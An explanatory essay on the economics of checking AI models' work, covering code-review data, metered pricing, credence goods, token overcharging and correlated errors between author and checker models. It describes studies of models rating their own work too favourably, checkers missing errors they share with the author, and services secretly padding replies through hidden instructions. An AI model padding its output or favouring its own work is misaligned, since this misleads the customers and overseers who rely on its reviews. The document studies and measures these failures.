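# Who checks an AI model's work: the incentives of AI providers to build or withhold independent verification

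## What does it mean to check an AI model's output, and who can do it?

Output verification means finding out whether a particular piece of an AI model's work, such as code, a report or a proof, is correct. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, here called providers, develop these models and sell the use of them. Many customers use the models to write software. For example, an online shop might ask a coding model to fix a billing program that applies last year's tax rate to some invoices. The model edits three files and submits the edit as a pull request, which is how programmers on GitHub propose a change to a working program. Someone at the shop, or a program the shop runs, must then accept or reject it. If the edit is wrong, customers will get wrong bills, and the shop may not find out for months.

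Decisions like the shop's are now common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex opened more than 400,000 pull requests on GitHub within two months of its release. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (a rough sign of popularity) and found no recorded review for 61%. Of the 12,975 that were reviewed, AI agents alone reviewed 59%, humans alone 10%, and a mixture of the two the rest. Requests with no recorded review may still have been checked, since a project's owner can read a change and accept it without comment. Human-written requests also often lack a review. In the projects where Duma and colleagues could compare the two, 35% of human-written requests and 29% of AI-written ones had none. But humans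 alone handled 25% of the reviewed requests from human programmers, compared with 8% of those from AI agents.

Human attention is the scarce input in checking AI output. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models the economy in terms of two costs. The cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and knowledge accumulate, while the cost of verifying the result stays high because it requires human time and experience. In this model, the gap between what machines can do and what people can afford to check keeps widening. This is theory, and a good automatic checker would weaken its central assumption. Some evidence suggests that AI-written code takes modestly more of a reviewer's time. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than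 on human-written code.

### Outputs, models and companies

People also use the word "verification" for testing a model and for auditing a company, and neither job would answer the shop's question.

Testing a model means setting it many tasks and measuring how it does across all of them. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes third-party assessments to confirm a developer's claims about a model's dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them. Other tests measure coding skill. Even if a model repairs 90% of the faults in such a test, the shop still has to check whether its tax edit is correct.

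An audit covers the whole developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", together with an evaluation of the company's systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor has deep access to non-public information and examines how the company protects its models from theft, uses them internally and makes safety decisions. Some proposed laws would give such work to an independent verification organisation, a private body that a government licenses or recognises to assess AI developers against set outcomes.

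This section covers output verification and discusses model tests and company audits only where they are relevant to it. For example, Brundage and colleagues count buggy code among the failures that developers need to prevent, and an auditor could examine whether a provider's checking tool works as advertised.

The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) separates verification, which shows that software matches its specification, from validation, which shows that it meets its intended purpose. The coding model could do exactly what the shop's request asked and still fail validation because the request named the wrong tax rate. Practitioners mostly don't separate the two, as the National Research Council noted, but the distinction matters because some means of checking can only do verification.

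### What each means of checking can establish

A checker can fail by passing faulty work, which is a missed error, or by rejecting sound work, which is a false alarm. A missed error leaves the shop with wrong bills, and a false alarm takes up a programmer's time. A checker that rejects everything misses no errors, so neither rate means much without the other.

The obvious way to check code is to run it. A test is a short program that feeds the code a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, which describes a benchmark built from real repairs to open-source programs, uses two kinds of test. Some fail before the repair and pass after it, which shows that the fault is gone. Others pass both before and after, which shows that the repair has not broken something else. The shop could test an invoice dated 2 January for the new rate and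 rerun a hundred old invoices that should come out unchanged. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, so an invoice in a foreign currency may still come out wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* also points out that programmers often write tests to confirm one specific change, and such tests can reject a different solution that is equally correct.

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, gives figures for both kinds of failure. METR had four maintainers (the people who decide what goes into an open-source program) judge 296 AI-written changes to three programs without telling them who wrote each one. Even after adjusting for inconsistency among the maintainers, METR found that they would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. The tests also rejected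 a valid fix in one of the 27 issues that METR checked for this error.

Some of the rejected changes failed to fix the fault or broke other code, but others worked and were badly written, which the tests were not designed to measure. That half is therefore not strictly a rate of missed errors. It is also a poor guide to current systems, because the models date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and each had only one attempt and could not respond to comments.

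In the same experiment, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. An expert can notice that the shop asked for the wrong thing, which no test will reveal. But experts are slow and expensive, and on this evidence two competent experts will often disagree about the final details.

A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks each step of a proof written in its formal language. A checked proof is much stronger evidence than a set of passing tests, because it shows that the conclusion follows from the premises in every case. People still have to judge whether the formal statement captures what they meant. To use a proof assistant on the billing program, the shop would first have to write "the right tax rate" as a precise formal statement, and most businesses have no such statement.

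The remaining option is a second AI model, which reads the edit and comments on it. This is cheap and quick, and it works on a market report or a legal memo, where there is nothing to run. But the second model gives only an opinion, and it is prone to shared errors, which are mistakes the author makes and the checker misses more often than expected by chance. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI* reports a warning from Catalini and his co-authors that two systems with the same assumptions can reinforce each other's errors and create false confidence. The risk should be greatest within a model family, meaning models from one developer that share training data and methods. A model may also show self-preference, rating its own work above equally good work by others. Much of the value of an outside checker depends on how large these effects are, which has to be measured.

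### Own, rival and neutral checks

A shop that uses an AI model to edit its code can have an edit checked in three ways. In the provider's own check, the shop uses a reviewing tool from the company that sold it the model. In a rival check, the shop sends the edit to a competing provider's model. In a neutral check, someone who sells neither model reviews the edit, such as a hired specialist or the shop's own programmer.

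When AI reviews AI-written code on GitHub, the product that wrote the code usually reviews it too. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.8 million AI-written pull requests up to April 2026 and found an AI review on 248,641 of them. The product that wrote the code reviewed it in 208,145 cases, and a different product did so in 45,269 (some requests got both). Among requests that got an AI review, Copilot, the assistant from GitHub's owner Microsoft, reviewed 95.7% of those it wrote, while other companies' tools reviewed nearly all of those written by Anthropic's Claude Code. CodeRabbit, a frequent reviewer, does not appear as an author.

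When one AI product reviews another's work, the two may still share a company or an underlying model. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb sorted cases by product, and they warn that this may not separate them by company or model. In 117 of the 45,269 cases, the two products belonged to the same company. The most common pairing of different products was Codex as author and Copilot as reviewer, and the count does not show which developer's model Copilot was using at the time.

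So "independent" needs taking apart. The National Research Council did this for the Space Shuttle, whose flight software several organisations checked. It asked whether the checkers had their own people and tools (technical independence), whether they chose for themselves what to examine and how (managerial independence), and whether someone other than the developers controlled their budget (financial independence). For AI output it helps to divide the managerial part again, since a checker may have full access and still have no right to publish. That gives four questions:

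- **Does the checker share the author's errors?** The Council wanted separate tools for the checkers wherever practicable, because a common tool can hide the same fault from both sides. A common underlying model could do the same.
- **Who pays it?** A reviewer that lives on fees from the provider has a reason to go easy on the provider's model. One that the shop pays does not, or at least not the same one.
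- **What may it see?** The provider can inspect every step that its model took on the way to the edit. An outsider may get the finished edit and nothing else.
- **Who decides on publication?** A reviewer might find that the model gets tax rates wrong as a matter of habit, tell the shop, and be bound by contract to tell nobody else. In assessments of whole models and companies, Brundage and colleagues observe, developers can substantially influence the timing, the scope and the publication of any work that draws on non-public information.

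A checker can do well on one question and badly on another. Suppose the shop hires and pays a small reviewing firm with no ties to the company that sold the shop its coding model. The firm reads the whole program, and the contract lets it publish. But if the firm's tool runs on the same coding model, it will tend to miss the errors that model made. At NASA, the Johnson Space Center's safety office was managerially independent of the Shuttle program because it reported to the centre's director, but the program's own office provided part of its money for checking software.

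Independence can also delay feedback. The US Air Force told the Council that the further its checkers were from the developers, the longer their findings took to reach the people who could use them. A provider's own check may return comments while the model is still working on the edit, an advantage that anyone arguing for outside checking has to account for.

### What the provider charges for, and what the buyer cannot see

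Models read and write text in tokens, short pieces that may be a whole word or part of one. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Damascus", which a model might produce as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". Providers usually charge by the token. Under this metered price, the shop pays a fixed amount for each token, so a long attempt to fix the tax fault costs more than a short one. Under a flat fee, it pays the same amount each month regardless of use. Under an outcome price, it pays for each accepted result, perhaps each edit that goes into the billing program. Whether a provider profits from more checking depends on the type of price and on whose model does the checking.

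The provider can observe the whole process by which the model produced the edit, while the shop sees only the edit and the bill. Economists call this an information asymmetry. It can lead to moral hazard, the temptation of a seller to act against a buyer who cannot see what the seller does. Artola Velasco and colleagues give a simple example. "Damascus" can be split into either two tokens or four, so a dishonest provider that bills by the token could report four instead of two and charge double for the same word. Their argument is that per-token pricing rewards overreporting, and it is not evidence that any provider does this. A larger concern for the shop is that a provider could secretly run a cheaper model than the one it sold, or skip a check it had promised, and the edit might look no different.

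A good whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it is a credence good. The standard survey, by Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, starts from a car mechanic who both tells the customer what is wrong and sells the repair. Three things can go wrong, and each has a counterpart at the shop:

| Problem | At the garage | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
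| Undertreatment | The car needs a major repair and gets a minor one | The tax code needs a redesign and gets a patch |
| Overtreatment | The car needs an adjustment and gets a new engine | One wrong line leads to a rewrite of three files |
| Overcharging | The customer pays for a new engine and gets an adjustment | The bill lists more tokens than the model produced |

Which of these frauds a buyer should worry about depends on what the buyer can verify. Dulleck and Kerschbamer reason that if the customer pays only when the car runs, the mechanic won't undertreat, and his most profitable fraud is to do the small repair and bill for the large one. If the customer can see which parts the mechanic replaced but not whether they needed replacing, the mechanic can't overcharge in this way but can overtreat by replacing parts unnecessarily.

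AI output fits the idea of a credence good closely but not perfectly. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck et al.) describes two definitions that economists use. In one, buyers do not know what they need but can observe how much good the purchase did them. In the other, quality is expensive to judge even after purchase. AI-written code often fits the second better, because the shop knows it wants correct bills but cannot cheaply tell whether it is getting them. Advice from a model is more like the mechanic's advice. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) treats a model that people consult as an expert whose expertise they cannot adequately evaluate. In both cases, part of the difficulty is the cost of checking. If the shop could buy a cheap check that it had reason to trust, the tax edit would be more like an ordinary purchase, and the provider would have less room to sell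 it a bad edit.

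## Does selling tokens make a provider want more checking or less?

A check on a model's work affects the provider's profit through several channels, and they do not all point the same way. For each task, the provider's gain from a check is:

*margin on checking tokens + margin on redone work + customers kept − sales lost when errors are exposed − other costs*

The margin is the price of the tokens minus the cost of producing them. A provider earns the first term only if it sells the check itself. The second term comes from further attempts, since a check that finds a fault usually leads to another attempt, and a customer who pays by the token pays for that too. The third is the future business of customers who would have left if the faulty work had reached them. But a customer who learns that one edit in five is wrong may buy fewer edits or try a competitor's model. The other costs include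 building the checking tool or giving an outsider the access it needs.

A provider can calculate the first two terms from its own accounts. The next two are much harder to know because they depend on what customers notice and how they react.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the online shop's tax edit is one of many tasks that cost the provider $5 each to serve and sell for $10. One result in five is wrong. A check costs $2 to run and sells for $4, whoever runs it. The provider's check finds 50% of errors and a rival's finds 70%. Neither raises false alarms. When a check finds an error, the provider redoes the task once at the usual price. Nobody checks the second attempt, which also has a one-in-five chance of being wrong.

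If the provider runs 100 tasks with no check, it makes $500 and 20 results are wrong. Its own check finds 10 of those 20. It redoes the 10 and gets two wrong again, so 12 errors remain. The provider now makes $750, or $7.50 a task, because it earns another $200 for the checks and $50 for the redone work. The rival's check finds 14 of the 20 errors, and 8.8 remain on average after the provider redoes those tasks. The rival keeps the money for checking, so the provider makes $570, including $70 for the redone work.

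| Per task | No check | Provider's own check | Rival's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results still wrong | 20% | 12% | 8.8% |
| Buyer pays, metered | $10.00 | $15.00 | $15.40 |
| Provider earns, metered | $5.00 | $7.50 | $5.70 |
| Provider earns, flat $10 fee | $5.00 | $2.50 | $4.30 |

The rival's check costs the buyer 40 cents more per task than the provider's and leaves 3.2 fewer errors per 100 tasks, so the buyer should prefer it to the provider's if an error does more than $12.50 of harm ($0.40 divided by 0.032). Compared with no check, the rival's costs $5.40 more per task and removes 11.2 errors per 100, so it is worth buying only if an error does more than about $48 of harm. For the provider's check, that threshold is $62.50. The provider's check is therefore never the buyer's best choice, but under a metered price it is the most profitable choice for the provider.

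In the last row, the $10 fee covers the task, the provider's own check and any second attempt, while the buyer pays separately for a rival's check. The provider's own check costs it $2 to run, plus an average of 50 cents in repairs. The rival's check costs the provider an average of 70 cents in repairs. The provider therefore does best if nobody checks, and second best if the buyer pays a rival to check.

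Selling tokens therefore makes a provider want more checking, as long as the provider sells the checking. It has only a weak reason to welcome a rival's check, worth 70 cents a task in this example, and a stronger reason to win that business for itself. Charging by the token also does little to reward a good check. Improving its own check to find 70% of errors would earn the provider 20 cents more per task from the extra repairs, while doubling the check's length without finding more errors would earn it $2 more if the customer kept buying.

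The example has so far ignored lost customers. Suppose each wrong result the buyer is left with costs the provider some amount in future business. Under metered pricing, the provider prefers the rival's check to its own once that amount exceeds $56.25, because the rival's check leaves fewer errors. Under the flat fee, the provider's own check becomes worth running at $31.25, and the rival's check becomes better than no check at $6.25.

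These sums are small compared with the value of a business customer, but most errors do not drive a customer away. If a customer is worth $5,000 in future profit and one wrong result in 100 makes a customer leave, each wrong result costs the provider $50 on average, and the metered provider would still rather sell its own weaker check. The rate at which errors drive customers away matters most here, and it may be very low for a credence good, since a shop that never discovers its wrong bills has no reason to switch.

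### The meter on the buyer's side

A provider that charges by the token earns more when customers run checks, but the added expense discourages customers from running them. *Stop Paying by the Syllable*, a blog essay from MPT Solutions, argues that this second effect is the greater concern. When every call to a model has a visible price, a team must decide whether each test run or extra review is worth paying for, and the team that supervises its models most carefully gets the largest bill. In the essay's example, a model looking for a bug in 600 lines of code produces about 8,000 tokens of reasoning and a 200-token fix, and the customer pays for all 8,200. A price per task or per user could cover the same work. The computing would cost just as much, but engineers would not have to decide whether each additional check was worth the money.

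This is a fair description of the buyer's position, and the worked example supports it. A buyer whose errors do $30 of harm will not buy either check at metered prices, so although the provider wants to sell checks, many buyers will decline them. Bundling the check into a fixed price moves its cost to the provider. Buyers then want checks, but the provider has a reason to run fewer or cheaper ones, and the customer may not be able to see that it has done so.

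Buyers have become more careful about tokens. In July 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as 'tokenmaxxing' fades as a corporate fad* quoted a Bain & Company consultant who said token costs at the large businesses her firm advises had been doubling almost every other month. She gave the example of 20,000 developers at $200 a month each, or $4 million a month. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'You just hired a million bad employees'*, cites a UBS estimate that token costs had become a real concern for about 60% of organisations. One AI firm told UBS that its spending on Anthropic's models had risen from $20,000 in December to almost $1 million in July. The firm did not want its staff to use the models less, but it had begun sending alerts when spending passed a threshold.

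None of this evidence separates checking from other uses of a model. Companies may have cut idle chat and kept their reviews, or they may have cut reviews first because skipping one does no immediate visible damage. Data that separated spending on reviews from other spending would show which they did, and a company such as GitHub, which bills code reviews separately, presumably has some.

### GitHub puts Copilot on a meter

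Until 1 June 2026, GitHub Copilot customers had an allowance of requests, and a short question could cost them the same as an autonomous coding session of several hours. GitHub (2026) called this unsustainable because the company had absorbed much of the rising cost of long sessions. It then moved Copilot plans to credits, which customers use up according to the tokens their work consumes, at the published rate for each model. Monthly prices stayed the same, and each plan included some credits. A code review uses credits and also running time on GitHub's own computers, which GitHub charges for separately.

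Users reacted immediately. In *GitHub just switched Copilot to metered billing*, Jacobs collected their complaints, including one from a customer who lost 21% of a month's credits in a day. Another developer had a productive day on 161 credits, worth $1.61, by asking only for small, deliberate changes. These are anecdotes from people who chose to post, but they agree with the blog essay's claim that a visible meter changes what engineers ask for.

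The worked example suggests that GitHub, as the provider, would promote more expensive reviews once customers paid for them by the token, and it did so within three months. Copilot offers reviews at several levels of effort. On 28 August 2026, GitHub announced that the default would move from the Lite level to the more expensive Balanced level a month later, and its notice of 2 October, *Copilot code review* (2026), confirmed the change. Customers who wanted to keep Lite had to select it. According to GitHub's documentation, a Lite review typically uses $0.05 to $1 of credits and a Balanced review $0.25 to $5.

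Whether customers get their money's worth is less clear. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) gives results from GitHub's own tests of updated versions of these levels and of a new one called Max:

| Level | Median cost per review | Estimated share of issues caught |
|---|---|---|
| Lite | $0.19 | 57% |
| Balanced | $1.18 | 61% |
| Max | $7.90 | 67% |

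Moving from Lite to Balanced multiplies the median cost by about six and catches four more issues in every hundred. That may be well worth the money for a program that sends out invoices, but probably not for a change to the colour of a button. In the same tests, 75% of Balanced's comments pointed to real issues, the highest share of any setting, which would be a reasonable case for making it the default.

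GitHub said the August changes were meant to provide a strong and consistent experience, and gave no separate reason for the new review level. Some of its other decisions were likely to reduce token use. On 25 June, less than four weeks after the meter started, it announced that it had made reviews significantly more cost-efficient. In November, it added an Adaptive setting that gives routine changes only a quick pass. A seller trying to use up tokens would not have made these changes, but one afraid of losing annoyed customers might well have, so the customer terms in the sum seem to matter somewhat.

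Two other facts limit what the case shows. Copilot runs models from several developers, and GitHub's margin on a review depends on what it pays them, so we can only guess at the size of its incentive. Also, on a plan with included credits, an extra review brings GitHub no extra revenue until the credits run out, so until then it has the same incentive as under a flat fee. Usage-based charges apply only after that.

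Customers also have less information about code review than about most Copilot features, where they can see which model is running and look up its price. According to GitHub's *How model pricing works*, GitHub selects the code review model automatically and does not disclose it, so the price per token may vary from one review to the next. The customer cannot tell from the bill whether the same model wrote and reviewed the tax edit.

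### Tokens that do no useful work

A buyer who pays by the token also has to trust the count. Artola Velasco and colleagues, whose "Damascus" example showed how a provider could bill two tokens as four, work out when this would be profitable. In their model, the provider's profit on a reply is the revenue from the tokens it reports, minus the cost of generating the actual tokens and any cost of the deception. If a token sells for *r* and costs *c* to generate, an honest provider makes 2*r* − 2*c* on "Damascus" and a dishonest one makes 4*r* − 2*c*, because reporting a different split of the word takes almost no computing. Competition can make this worse, because a dishonest newcomer could advertise a lower price per token, report more tokens, and take customers from an honest provider while earning the same amount on each reply.

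Making providers publish how likely the model was to produce each token would make overcharging harder but would not rule it out. Models commonly choose the next token from a short list of likely candidates, so the published probabilities could expose a strange split of a word as one the model could not have produced. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest split that still looks plausible is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. But a provider can overcharge without finding the longest split. The researchers' simple algorithm breaks up a few tokens, checks once whether the result is plausible, and reports the true count if it is not. On 600 prompts, a provider that used it with a small Llama model could overcharge by up to 11.2% when the list of candidates was long, but by only 0.28% when it was shorter. The researchers had set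 the model to produce unusually varied text, as people do for creative writing, so the scope for overcharging is probably smaller for work like the tax edit.

They propose charging by the character, since "Damascus" has eight characters however it is split into tokens. They prove that if a price adds up token by token and leaves the provider nothing to gain from misreporting, it must depend only on the characters in the text. A provider could switch by multiplying its token price by the average number of tokens per character. If it charged $10 per million tokens and its model used one token for every four characters, the new price would be $2.50 per million characters. The provider's margin would then vary from reply to reply. In their experiments with the Llama model, a provider with a 20% margin would still have made a profit on 92.4% of replies, and the losses came mainly from text with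 few characters per token, such as replies in languages other than English. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps per-token pricing and instead describes a statistical test that compares reported counts with an estimate of how many tokens the model would normally use for the same text.

These remedies make billing honest but don't show whether the work is right. Under a price per character, an edit that charges 19% tax where the law requires 21% would cost the same as the correct edit, because both have the same number of characters. Artola Velasco and colleagues also concede that such a price would not stop a provider from making its model wordier.

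Wordiness is the more troubling possibility for checking, because a provider can report every token truthfully and still sell customers more than they need. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, tried five ways a provider could secretly lengthen replies, including a hidden instruction to give more detail. On four openly available models, each method made the average reply more than ten times as long, while accuracy fell by only 1.88 percentage points on average. They then built a test for customers that sends a question twice, once unchanged and once with an added push towards a longer answer. The push normally makes the reply much longer, but it adds little if the service already pads its replies.

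When Chen and colleagues ran the test on 15 commercial services, it flagged seven. In their laboratory trials the test raised false alarms less than 2% of the time, so seven is far more than one would expect by chance. This result does not show that seven companies set out to inflate bills, because Chen and colleagues count any undisclosed change that lengthens billable replies, even one the provider believes will improve them. The trials also covered only four models, and a commercial model whose training made it wordy might react to the test similarly.

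A metered review is open to the same abuse, and the customer would struggle to notice because a long review looks thorough. The provider would also earn money from false alarms. If its check in the worked example wrongly rejected one sound result in ten, the provider would earn another 40 cents a task from redoing work that needed no repair, and the buyer would pay 80 cents for it. This is overtreatment, as when a mechanic installs an unnecessary new engine, and the extra charge would look like the result of careful checking.

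### Cheaper tokens, and where the profit goes

A provider has less reason to sell checks when its margin on tokens is smaller, and token prices have been falling. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports figures from Ramp, a company that manages business spending. American businesses on Ramp's platform paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and $0.68 in September. The average was $0.48 for OpenAI's models and $0.90 for Anthropic's. The overall average fell partly because of price cuts, including an 80% cut on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and partly because customers moved to cheaper models.

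List prices vary much more than these averages suggest. Jacobs reported that in June, a million output tokens through Copilot cost about $1.25 from the small GPT-5.4 nano and about $30 from GPT-5.5. OpenAI has since released successors to both models. Averages like Ramp's are presumably lower because businesses send models far more text than they get back, and providers charge less for input than for output.

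Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, expect margins to keep shrinking. When several firms sell nearly the same thing and customers can switch easily, each firm has a reason to undercut the others until the price falls to the cost of producing one more unit. They argue that the leading models fit this description unusually well, since at least three companies keep pace at the frontier and software tools let customers move between them with little effort. In the worked example, a task would then sell for $5 and a check for $2. The provider would make no profit on the check or the redone work, whoever did the checking, so the first two terms of the sum would be zero. Checks would be more attractive to buyers, but the provider would have a reason to care about them only if it feared losing customers.

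Catalini and colleagues argue that a provider's profit in such a market would move to verification and liability. Their model starts from the cost of having an expert check a task, which they write as *w* × *t* / *S*, where *S* is the expert's experience, *w* is the wage for that experience, and *t* is the time before anyone can tell whether the work was right. Experienced checkers work faster, but the model assumes that wages rise more quickly than experience does, so the fields that need the best experts are also the most expensive to check. Delay also raises the cost. A wrong invoice may go unnoticed for months, whereas a person can judge a picture of a cat in a second. They think this explains why the first popular uses of AI were ones where people could check the result almost immediately.

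A company that puts an AI model to work, which in the running example is the shop, will pay for a check only up to the amount that it stands to lose itself. The paper's model therefore predicts too little checking. Suppose a wrong invoice does $100 of harm, $70 of which falls on the shop's customers and never comes back to the shop. The rival's check would prevent $11.20 of harm per task for an extra $5.40, so it is worth buying for society as a whole. But the shop would save only $3.36, so it does not buy the check. More generally, each company spends on checking until one more unit of effort costs as much as the company's share of the resulting benefit. As that share falls to zero, so does the checking. Buyers also cannot tell careful sellers from careless ones, and the careless ones charge less.

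If the law or a contract makes someone pay for the harm, both the incentive to check and the product being sold change. Catalini and colleagues expect software companies to stop competing on the work itself, which cheap computing makes available to everyone, and to compete on their ability to guarantee it. Murray reports that Catalini calls this "liability as a service". The winners would need enough capital to pay for failures and good enough information to keep them rare, and Catalini and colleagues think a few large guarantors might end up with most of the business. This section doesn't cover whether any provider has offered such terms or whether they work, because those questions concern outcome pricing and liability rather than token sales.

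Under this theory, a provider that sells tokens today has mixed incentives about outside checks. It has reason to invest in verification, which Catalini and colleagues regard as a firm's most defensible advantage, but that advantage is defensible only if others lack it. Records of where a model fails would be among the most valuable things the provider owned, so it would have little reason to share them with a competitor or with a neutral checker who might publish them.

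The theory also implies that a provider's own check can make things worse. As computing gets cheaper, an AI check will cost less than an expert, so companies will buy more AI checks. Because the checker shares errors with the model it checks, true reliability can then fall while the recorded amount of checking goes up. Catalini and colleagues assume these shared errors rather than measure them.

### Would competition force providers to reveal quality?

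An economist might argue that if customers care about errors, the provider with the fewest will want to prove it, and the rest will have to follow. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made the classic version of this argument in separate papers in 1981. Suppose three providers have error rates of 5%, 20% and 35%, and customers know these rates but not which provider has which. If nobody publishes anything, customers assume 20% for each. The best provider gains by publishing its 5%. Customers then expect an average of 27.5% from the other two, so the middle one publishes too. Customers can then infer that the last provider's rate is 35%, so they learn every provider's error rate without a regulator requiring disclosure.

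The argument holds only under some strong conditions. A seller can stay silent but must not lie, or customers must at least be able to catch a lie. Customers must also know that the seller has the information, since otherwise the seller might be silent because it doesn't know. And publishing the information must cost little.

These conditions nearly hold for some of what AI models do. Narayanan and Kapur point out that developers and outsiders test models on hundreds of benchmarks, which is how customers know that the leading models are so close in performance. A provider with a good score on a public coding benchmark has a strong reason to advertise it, and others can rerun the test. Even here, disclosure is partial, because a published score can be true and still mislead, as METR's experiment with maintainers suggests. The score is also only an average across tasks, so the shop would still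 have to check its tax edit.

The argument fails at its first step for credence goods. A shop that cannot tell whether an edit is correct cannot dispute a provider's claim to be wrong only 5% of the time, even if the true rate is 35%. Customers have no reason to believe such claims, so an honest provider gains nothing by publishing its error rate, and the others feel no pressure to follow. A provider may not even know its error rate on work like the shop's, because it never learns which invoices were wrong.

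Narayanan and Kapur suggest, as one of their more speculative points, that buyers of AI help with writing or matters of judgement will rely on reputation and trust, as they do with lawyers and consultants. That would weaken price competition and make customers slow to switch, even when switching is technically easy. If so, some providers would have something to lose from a trusted check that let customers compare results, because competition would again push their prices down to cost. A provider that expected to do well in the comparison would have reason to want the check, at least until the others caught up.

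The disclosure argument therefore cannot explain how a trusted outside check would arise, because it depends on customers being able to confirm what a seller publishes. But the argument would apply if a cheap and trustworthy neutral check existed and customers knew that any provider could use it. A refusal would then start to look like the silence of the 35% provider.

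## How much does a checker from another developer add?

A wrong edit reaches the online shop's billing program only if the coding model makes a mistake and the checker then misses it. If the two fail independently of each other, the chance of both happening is the product of two rates:

*errors that survive = a × m*

Here *a* is the share of tasks the author gets wrong, and *m* is the share of tasks on which the checker would pass a wrong answer. If *a* is 20% and *m* is 30%, the checker passes a wrong answer on 6 tasks in 100.

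Independence means that the tasks that defeat the author are no harder for the checker than any others. This is unlikely when both are language models. An obscure tax rule that confuses one model may well confuse another, and it is likelier still to confuse a second copy of the same model. Shared errors of this kind add a second term:

*errors that survive = a × m + r × √(a(1 − a) × m(1 − m))*

The new quantity, *r*, is the correlation between the two kinds of failure. It is 0 when they are independent and rises as they occur on the same tasks more often. With the same failure rates of 20% and 30% and a correlation of 0.3, about 11.5 edits in 100 are wrong and still pass the check, almost twice as many as when the failures are independent. The checker is as good as before on the average task, but it now misses more than half of this author's errors. In the earlier profit example, the rival's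 check found 70% of errors and the provider's own check found 50%. A correlation of about 0.22 would be enough to reduce the 70% to 50%.

A catch rate measured on other people's mistakes is therefore a poor guide to how well a checker will catch the mistakes of the shop's coding model. A rival model's mistakes will rarely be completely uncorrelated with the coding model's either, because some tasks are hard for every model. By going to another developer, the shop can only hope for a lower correlation than the provider's own checker would have.

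### Checking within and across model families

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had models check their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from models in other families. They used 37 openly available models and nine sets of problems, including Sudoku, school mathematics and science questions. The checker read a problem and a proposed answer, reasoned about them, and labelled the answer correct or incorrect.

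Their main measure is the "verifier gain", which is the share of correct answers among those the checker accepts, minus the share of correct answers overall. Suppose a model answers correctly 80% of the time, and a checker accepts 95% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Then 90.5% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 10.5 percentage points. If the checker accepted 60% of the wrong answers instead, the gain would fall to 6.4 points.

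The gain was smallest when models checked themselves, larger within a family and largest across families. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and slightly less likely to accept them from other families. The strongest families in the study, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, gained almost nothing from checking themselves. Lu and colleagues suspect that these models had already checked their work while solving the problems. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the two older families. If so, a provider whose model already checks its work as it goes has less to gain from selling a separate check by the same model.

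They also found that the more alike two models' answers were, the more often one accepted the other's mistakes, even when the models came from different families.

This is good evidence for using a different model, but weaker evidence for using a different developer. The study counts Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, though both come from Alibaba, and the DeepSeek models it tested are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further. A provider might therefore get some of the benefit of cross-family checking by checking its newest model with one of its own from a different family. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and none was a leading commercial system.

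The gains also depended on the kind of task. They were highest for Sudoku, logic and mathematics, where checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, and lower for factual questions, where the checker needs much the same knowledge as the author. Checking the shop's tax edit takes both reasoning and factual knowledge, because the checker must follow the code and know the tax rate.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested a check that takes less compute. They fed one model's answer to a second model and measured how improbable each token was under that model. They scored this signal by the chance that it ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a broad multiple-choice exam, the signal scored 0.73 on average, while the answering model's own uncertainty scored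 0.59. The model's own uncertainty helps so little because it misses errors the model makes confidently.

On the exam, the signal's quality had no clear relation to the gap in ability between the two models, which suggests that the second model can help by being different, even if it isn't better. But on trivia questions without a supporting text, a more knowledgeable model from the same family did better than one from another family. When a small Llama model answered, a larger Llama scored 0.94 at spotting its errors, while a Qwen model of about the larger Llama's size scored 0.74. The larger Llama also knew more of the answers (67%, compared with 59% for the Qwen model). These were all small models, with at most 8 billion parameters.

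### One review or two

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes closest to showing what one more review finds and from whom a shop should buy it. The study used 30 Korean texts written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each text contained five planted errors, for a total of 150. Claude reviewed the texts under four arrangements, and three models from OpenAI and Google reviewed them under six more. Each arrangement had 90 sessions, for a total of 900.

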